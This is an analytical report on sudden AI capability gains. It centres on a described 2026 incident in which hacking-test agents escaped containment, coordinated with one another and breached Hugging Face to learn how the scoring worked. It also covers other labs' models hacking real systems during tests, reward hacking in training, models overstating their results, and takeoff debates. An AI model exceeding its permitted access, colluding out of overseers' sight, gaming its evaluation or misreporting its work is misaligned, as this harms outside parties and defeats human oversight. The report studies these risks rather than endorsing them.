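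The most convincing test would be for Anthropic to repeat the reinforcement learning from the same pretrained network without the security tasks, then compare how many exploits the two versions write. Another run could keep the tasks but never reward getting around a restriction. Repeating the full training of a leading model would be very expensive, but smaller models or shorter runs might show the direction of the effect. Someone would still have to decide which tasks count as security, since fixing an ordinary memory bug and fixing a vulnerability are often the same job.

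## The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of AI systems hacking a target that nobody had given them. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated in the attack, and the usual hacking tests don't measure that kind of cooperation.

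### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws on which Mythos Preview had written 157 exploits. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its public products. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to refuse requests to hack.

The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. According to its technical report, OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the research model ran about 95% of the agents involved. Wijk and Cotra work for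 METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but chose the period they examined and could redact confidential material.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations after dealing with an earlier break-in by agents on its own systems |
| 8 | Agents make contact with one another and reach the internet |
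| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that were already public |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and the company shuts them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping its ExploitGym runs |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents with the intrusion |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

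The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged the problem, and staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so they used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

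OpenAI discovered its own part in the intrusion because the agents had gone on to attack its research systems, which set off the alert on 19 July. The company had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and allowed it to continue. OpenAI also had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

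### How far the goal was from hacking

ExploitGym is a hacking test, so OpenAI was looking for hacking skill, but not for its use against an outside company. The system clearly overstepped, but because its assigned task already involved hacking, the case is a weak test of whether a system with an ordinary goal would turn to hacking.

Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and some added that attacking it was unethical. Of the 533 agents using the shared message board at that stage, more than 90% joined the attack anyway. A few refused, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a person.

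Much of this behaviour came from tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI allowed them to work, the more likely they were to join the other agents.

Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, was incomplete. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the public description of ExploitGym, which says that an answer counts only if the model found it using the intended flaw. Many were therefore looking for data at Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

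The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven were seeking information about the scoring system or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

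The agents were also wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so they could have earned full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

The 66 agents with a broader interest in access fit the argument that some means are useful for almost any goal, but they are limited evidence for it because they all came from the same test and had nearly the same goal. OpenAI's earlier training runs provide better examples. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried to break into an internal service to reach them, and failed. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a website with no setting for the time. It took full control of the computer it was using and changed the time. Neither task had anything to do with security, so both cases fit the argument, although they happened on a much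 smaller scale and inside OpenAI's own systems.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The best argument that the ability was foreseeable is in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The attack required chaining at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. But models had already found such vulnerabilities in real software and completed long simulated attacks on company networks, so Epoch AI did not find the ability surprising. It accepted that the exact details would have been hard to predict, and it treated the models' choice to attack as a separate matter.

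Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had the opposite reaction. She wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or one agent that had started several helpers. Instead, she and her colleagues found about 1,200 agents from separate runs, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. She was also surprised that agents were willing to damage their own chances in order to help one another.

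These judgements are compatible because they are mostly about different things. Epoch AI asked whether the models had the skill to carry out such an attack. Cotra described what a large number of agents did together and why, and she calls scale, cooperation and ambition dimensions of propensity. Epoch AI also wrote five weeks before the investigators published their findings, when OpenAI had named two models but had not described the cooperation.

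A strength of Epoch AI's argument is that the test results were public before July, although their implications are easier to see in hindsight. Its weakness is that the simulated networks had no active defenders. Hugging Face did, but the agents still got far into its systems before it stopped them. OpenAI also concluded that abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. Before the intrusion, a cautious reader of the benchmarks could have thought this likely but not certain.

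Part of the behaviour also had a precedent. Epoch AI mentions a case reported by AISI, in which testers accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge. The model tried to get into the testing infrastructure and triggered a security alert. Someone who knew of this case could reasonably have worried about running ExploitGym, which was known to contain many impossible tasks.

The cooperation was much harder for outsiders to foresee. People at OpenAI were better placed to foresee it, because agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May. At least one team had noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the problems in early July did not know how significant it was. This kind of surprise happens when information doesn't reach the right people, and better forecasting of AI progress would not have prevented it.

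### Whether unplanned cooperation is a new capability

Whether this was a capability jump depends on whether the system is one agent or the whole group. No single agent needed a new skill to read a message or reply to it, but the group seems to have done things that none of the agents could have done alone.

Wijk and colleagues give a good example. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never observe how the scoring works, however skilled it is or however much time it has. In the group, some agents submitted early, or risked ruining their own tasks, so that others could learn something about the scoring. One agent with a large budget directed much of this work and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

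Sharing can also make a long attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose a break-in takes five steps, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding the next step in a day. If 700 agents work separately for five days, the chance that at least one of them finds a new step every day is 700 × 0.005⁵, or about two in a billion. If they share each step as soon as one of them finds it, the chance that the group finds a given step within a day is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97%, and the chance that it finds all five in five days is 0.97⁵, or 86%.

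Real agents would gain less than this. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so 700 copies are worth fewer than 700 independent attempts. The agents also got in each other's way. Some ignored requests to wait, and others overwrote shared work or were mistaken for one another. One agent proposed a risky plan to the group and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Still, the example shows how a group could succeed at a task that would seem far out of reach when agents are tested individually.

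It is unclear how much the cooperation added. The investigators judged that single agents could not have got as far, but they had no comparison group. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. OpenAI could measure the effect of cooperation by giving two equal groups of agents the same hard tasks and token budgets in a sealed environment, and letting only one group communicate.

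The cooperation was only partly unintended. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents and gives them an official tool for it, and it had trained the research model specifically for collaboration. But it did not intend agents with separate tasks to find each other and work together. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from the official training. If so, the ability was a by-product of training, as exploit writing may have been.

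For anyone testing models, a channel between agents has much the same practical effect as better scaffolding. It can bring out ability that was already there, which a test that runs each agent alone will miss. The group's ability was new to the people responsible for containing the agents, even if they already knew each agent's skills.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The task was to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

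| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly called them a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
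| Internal research model | Tested the internet and decided that it was a replica | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think they were attacking a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic identifies two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on the task even when this could do harm.

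The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points midway through the incident and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

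Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misbehaviour. Each involved a single copy of a model that stuck to its assigned exercise. The company found no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything. METR is to investigate the same incidents independently. Anthropic's assessment does not cover another incident that AISI reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

Less is known about the case at Meta. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) reports that Meta had told its model to hack test targets, and the model hacked a real company instead. Meta's first statement was brief, and it is unclear how the model interpreted its surroundings. Google also confirmed in 2026 that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

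Configuration errors gave the models at Anthropic and Meta access to the internet, while OpenAI's agents had to find a way out (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The OpenAI case is therefore much better evidence about ability. The other cases show that models can break into some real systems once they have internet access. This did not require the jump of April 2026, since the early version of Opus 4.6 did it in January.

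### Learning to break in and deciding to

All these models had a goal and a shortcut to it that involved someone else's computer. How often a model takes such a shortcut can change greatly while its ability stays the same. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate fell by up to a factor of 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Different instructions do not remove a model's hacking skill, so most of the drop must come from a lower propensity to use it.

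Tests of Anthropic's models support the same conclusion. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time, although it was about as good at attacking simulated networks. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates outside the simulation.

The incidents therefore provide little evidence about how the models learned to hack, but OpenAI's search of its training records is more informative. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and earned a high reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems in ways the task did not allow became more common, and some of them also earned reward.

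This supports part of the conjecture that Mythos Preview practised hacking on its own training environment, because such attacks did happen at OpenAI and sometimes earned reward. Here too, though, reward may make a model attempt more attacks without making it better at them. Checking this would require knowing how often attempts of equal difficulty succeeded early and late in training, and OpenAI has not published those figures.

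The records contain slightly more evidence about cooperation. Over the same kind of training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious forms, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents were already using an improvised message board. By July the model had probably had practice at working with unfamiliar agents, whereas nobody has shown that it had similar practice at breaking into systems.

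## Past technologies, forecasts and the dispute over larger jumps

The best-measured jump so far, in exploit writing, equaled about seven months of progress. A jump of several years' progress would be much harder to prepare for, and researchers disagree about how likely one is. Some of the disagreement is about how technologies usually improve, and there is historical evidence on that.

### How often technologies have jumped

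The research group AI Impacts searched for past cases of abrupt technological progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends. The group began with inventions suspected of having caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and then looked for related measures with enough historical data.

The researchers scored each new record by how many years early it came. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then, after five years, rose from 600 to 800, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. They noted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

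Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
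| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
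| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

These sizes depend heavily on the choice of trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that. The sizes also depend on the choice of measure. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

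Several of the large jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up all at once in the record for crossing speed.

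Someone who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have expected this. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to coast across an ocean. Exact scoring similarly hid the progress of language models, because a model got no credit until its whole answer was right.

Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, the critical mass of material needed for a chain reaction, but they were harder to predict. They relied on newly discovered physics, and the US government spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on them almost as soon as scientists understood they were possible.

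Other jumps came from sacrificing everything else for one feature. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but they were small and could barely be aimed at anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous ship, ran at a loss for years. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features such as ship size, and 0.7 per trend for everything else. Hacking ability is likewise a side feature of a model that a company sells for programming. The parallel is loose, though, because the ship's size was deliberate. The study covers sudden progress in general, and nearly all its examples are things people were trying to achieve.

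On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once every thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those passed a stricter test, as its author assumed, 8% of the technologies would have a large, robust jump, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' sample.

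A scale of years is also hard to apply to a field as fast as AI. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a ten-year jump would mean more than 25 doublings at once, making the tasks about 50 million times as long. Comparing ratios makes more sense. A lead of seven months corresponds to tasks about 2.8 times as long as the trend predicted. The 1987 superconductor worked at about three times the temperature of the previous year's, and the first transatlantic plane was four times as fast as a liner. By this standard, the jump in exploit writing was nearly as large as some of the century-long jumps in the table.

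### Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

Two of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied were from AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years' progress. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so steadily that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* calls a four-year jump in 2008 notable.

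Go is the usual counterexample. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and for decades programs were much weaker than good human players. In October 2015, AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, the following March, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that this came a decade before many experts had thought possible. Hassabis leads DeepMind, but the president of the British Go Association, quoted in Brundage's (2016) *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, called the first victory a "large, sudden jump in strength" at the time.

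In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted that Go programs would overtake people in four years, which was only about a year too early. But progress then slowed, so the same method would probably have given a later date in early 2015.

The earlier trend also came from much smaller efforts. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, notes that programs at a 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. One programmer had done most of the work on Zen, a leading earlier program. If DeepMind had entered the field five years earlier with a growing budget, the same progress might have looked gradual.

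AlphaGo therefore suggests that a jump is likely when a well-funded team takes on a problem that others have worked on with little money. A jump is less likely in fields where the largest companies already spend as much as they can, though one could still happen in a skill that nobody has funded if a company suddenly begins training for it. However, DeepMind was trying to win at Go, so AlphaGo is evidence only about the size of jumps and not about unintended ones.

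### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute over larger jumps is between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They discussed it at length in September 2021, starting from an essay Christiano wrote in 2018.

Christiano's argument has three main parts:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely capable AI system, somebody can build a slightly worse one.
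2. The slightly worse system would be almost as useful, so it would already change the world a great deal.
3. Because it would be so valuable, companies will compete to build it as early as possible. Once they are spending enormous sums, they will have found most of the easy improvements, and it will be hard for any of them to leap ahead.

Paul Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

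Yudkowsky mainly disputes the second part. He accepts that an earlier system will contain most of the same technology, but denies that it must have most of the same effect. His example is a nuclear reactor, where each generation of a chain reaction multiplies the number of neutrons by some factor. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if the factor is 0.999 and about 22 billion if it is 1.001. The two reactors are almost identical, and the one with the higher factor may be only an hour newer.

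He thinks general intelligence has a threshold of this kind. Human brains evolved while people were making stone tools and outwitting one another, but the same brains can build nuclear plants. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same biological equipment and can't build them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, that an AI could cross a similar line. Once it was good enough at solving unfamiliar problems, it could master physics, biological engineering and human psychology at about the same time, because the same general skill would apply to all three.

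Christiano replies that evolution never selected apes for building power plants. He argues that progress is usually smooth on whatever a process is optimising, but that other features can change very quickly. AI companies will optimise for usefulness, so he expects it to rise smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of skills, whatever evolution was selecting for.

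Christiano's case for smooth progress covers only the abilities developers are working towards, so it does not extend to unintended ones. Someone can agree with him about AI's overall usefulness and still expect sudden gains in particular skills such as hacking. Yudkowsky expects general intelligence to come from a project that aims for it, not by accident. On his and Soares's account, the unplanned part would be the many specific skills that arrive with it.

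They also expect different things to happen along the way.

| Observation | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | Grows much faster for years before the most powerful systems exist | Grows at about its normal rate until AI suddenly kills everyone |
| Predecessors of a decisive system | Could do nearly the same things and earned a lot of money | May have been prototypes of little practical use |
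| AI's ability to improve AI | Rises gradually until it overtakes human researchers | Goes from mediocre to great within about a month, or less |

Progress since 2021 fits Christiano's account somewhat better. He thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to block most large uses. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Models slightly worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits also came out around the same time, GPT-5.4 a month earlier and GPT-5.5 in the same month. But none of this refutes Yudkowsky, who had also said that he would be only mildly surprised by ten years of valuable AI products without general intelligence.

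### How gradual progress can become dangerous suddenly

A position between these two is that an AI system's underlying ability may rise steadily while its chance of succeeding at something dangerous rises quickly from very low to very high.

Chess ratings are a good example because they have a simple formula. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

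Suppose a chess program starts 250 rating points below a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year. Its expected score against the grandmaster is 19% at the start and 81% ten years later. Over the same period, its chance of winning a majority of games in an 11-game match with no draws rises from about 1% to about 99%. Someone who looked only at who won the match would see a likely loss become a likely win, even though the program's rating rose by the same amount every year.

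The same can happen when an attacker has to get past a defence. A model that is slightly too unreliable to complete an attack does little damage, but its successor may complete most of the attacks it tries. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing would still get caught and so would have good reason to behave. An AI that can hide everything would no longer have that reason. This example is partly about propensity, but a small gain in ability would cause the change in behaviour.

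Progress can also be continuous but too fast to manage. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but deadly. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of it. AI far above human level follows within another year. Capabilities don't jump in this model, but a government that needed five years to pass and enforce a law would be too late.

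On this view, whether anyone is measuring the right thing matters more than whether a curve is smooth. In the chess example, the rating would have given years of warning and match results very little.

### The forecasting record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, which leaves less time to prepare for large gains than accurate forecasts would. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

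Here are some of the forecasts Todd discusses.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
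| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in an earlier tournament also underestimated language models' scores on three tests, and that superforecasters underestimated them the most.

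There are exceptions. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measures they could check had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70–90%.

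People who followed AI closely predicted its progress quite well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on one programming test by 7 percentage points and underestimated the score on a test of computer use by about 13.

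Respondents' largest error on a benchmark was in hacking. They expected the best score on Cybench to rise from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82%. This does not prove that hacking ability jumped, because many respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might draw scrutiny. Still, respondents were roughly right about mathematics and programming but 20 points too low on hacking, the skill that showed the clearest jump a few months later.

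Most of these errors concern the speed of a trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. An outsider who expected the slower trend would have been repeatedly surprised by models that were exactly on the faster one. Someone who got the speed wrong would also miss on several tests at once, so five bad forecasts of this kind should be counted as closer to one mistake than to five.

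Mathematics may be different. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and real discoveries. The gap was small. Scores on hard problems had been climbing for more than a year, and eventually the same skill was enough to solve problems that nobody had solved. This resembles the transatlantic flight. The gain was intended, since companies were trying hard to improve their models at mathematics, but it shows how far a forecast can miss when the forecaster misplaces a threshold.

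### Broad ability and single skills

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily before and after its pace changed in 2024, and no model has been far from the trend line. The clearest recent departure from it is Claude Fable 5.2, which beat the previous record by five points in November 2026. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months of progress, and part of the gain was expected from the trend anyway. Mantell and Stewart say that AI's contribution to AI research might be speeding up progress, but caution that this result is only one data point.

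Single skills seem to move less steadily. Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's general index while it was about seven months ahead in hacking. Some of that difference is what averaging would produce in any case. Suppose an index averages 15 skills, each of which tends to be about 10 months ahead of or behind its own trend. If the skills vary independently, the average will typically be off by 10 ÷ √15, or 2.6 months. The more general formula is

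typical error of the average = 10 × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ 15)

where r is the correlation between the skills. With a correlation of 0.5 the typical error is 7.3 months, and with 0.9 it is 9.5. Averaging gives almost no protection if the skills all jump together.

This is another form of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares. If many skills depend on one general ability that can cross a threshold, their jumps should be highly correlated and the index should sometimes leap, but so far it has not. In 2026, hacking and mathematics improved dramatically, but other skills improved much less, and the index stayed within a few months of its trend. That is evidence against a broad threshold at the levels of ability AI has reached. It is only weak evidence about higher levels, because abilities up to the chimpanzee level would also have looked steady before humans appeared.

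A smooth index also doesn't rule out a jump in a particular skill. A seven-month jump in one of 15 equally weighted skills would move the average by about two weeks. OpenAI's proposal to limit models by their loss has the same weakness, since a single broad measure can stay on trend while a dangerous skill improves suddenly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most likely way for progress to become much faster is for AI to take over AI research, because each improvement would then help produce the next. If AI doubled researchers' output in 12 months, then again in six, then in three, and the time kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit within 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. Something would run short before then, such as the computing power needed for experiments. Christiano used a sequence like this to describe gradual acceleration, so even acceleration that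 starts gradually can lead to very fast progress.

OpenAI published some of the most direct evidence in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

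If a 46% success rate meant that AI instantly did 46% of all the work, and people still did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller, since the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they still have to check the results. It could be larger if agents also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

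The same month, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the member who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

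Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, provides contrary evidence. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. Two models that had not seen the human method fell far short despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

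The OpenAI and Epoch AI results are compatible, because long projects require many successes. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks and a project requires it to complete ten in a row, it will finish about one project in 2,400 without help. A researcher who checks each step and redoes the failures can still save a lot of time by using the agent. Inventing a method also takes good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and short, well-defined tasks hardly measure that judgement.

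OpenAI's figures are therefore better evidence that AI is already useful in research, and Epoch AI's test is better evidence about how close it is to working alone. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires AI's ability to work alone to improve very quickly. That could happen, since the success rate on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months and reliability on short tasks has a large effect on long ones. If the rate rose from 46% to 90%, an agent would finish 35% of the ten-task projects. But one company's estimate of its own speed-up is weak support for such an exact date.

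Companies are deliberately pursuing faster research, so the acceleration would be intended, but it would also make unintended gains arrive sooner. If research went five times as fast, a by-product gain worth seven months of ordinary progress could arrive in six weeks. Testers and defenders would have to work much faster too.

### Results that would count for each side

Epoch AI could repeat its test with each new generation of models, using a human method the models had not seen. If scores climbed through 30% and 60% of the human gain while companies gradually came to rely on AI systems to do research, that would fit Christiano's account. A rise from 15% to well over 100% in one generation would fit Yudkowsky's better, especially if spending had not risen much. The test gives partial credit, so a sudden rise could not come merely from all-or-nothing scoring.

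The best evidence for Soares would be a simultaneous jump in several skills that had previously improved separately. For example, one model might be a year ahead of trend in hacking, biology and AI research, even though its developer had changed the training for only one of them. Christiano's view would gain support if each dangerous skill first appeared in a clumsy, expensive form, months before a reliable one.

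Another year of smooth progress would only slightly favor the gradual account, because both sides expect most years to be smooth. Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's view seemed to make few distinctive predictions before the end. Suppose a smooth year has a probability of 95% under the gradual account and 80% under the threshold account. Someone who started with even odds would be about 70% confident in the gradual account after five smooth years. A single broad jump would then cut that confidence to about 37%, below the initial 50%, because a jump has a probability of 5% under the gradual account and 20% under the threshold account.
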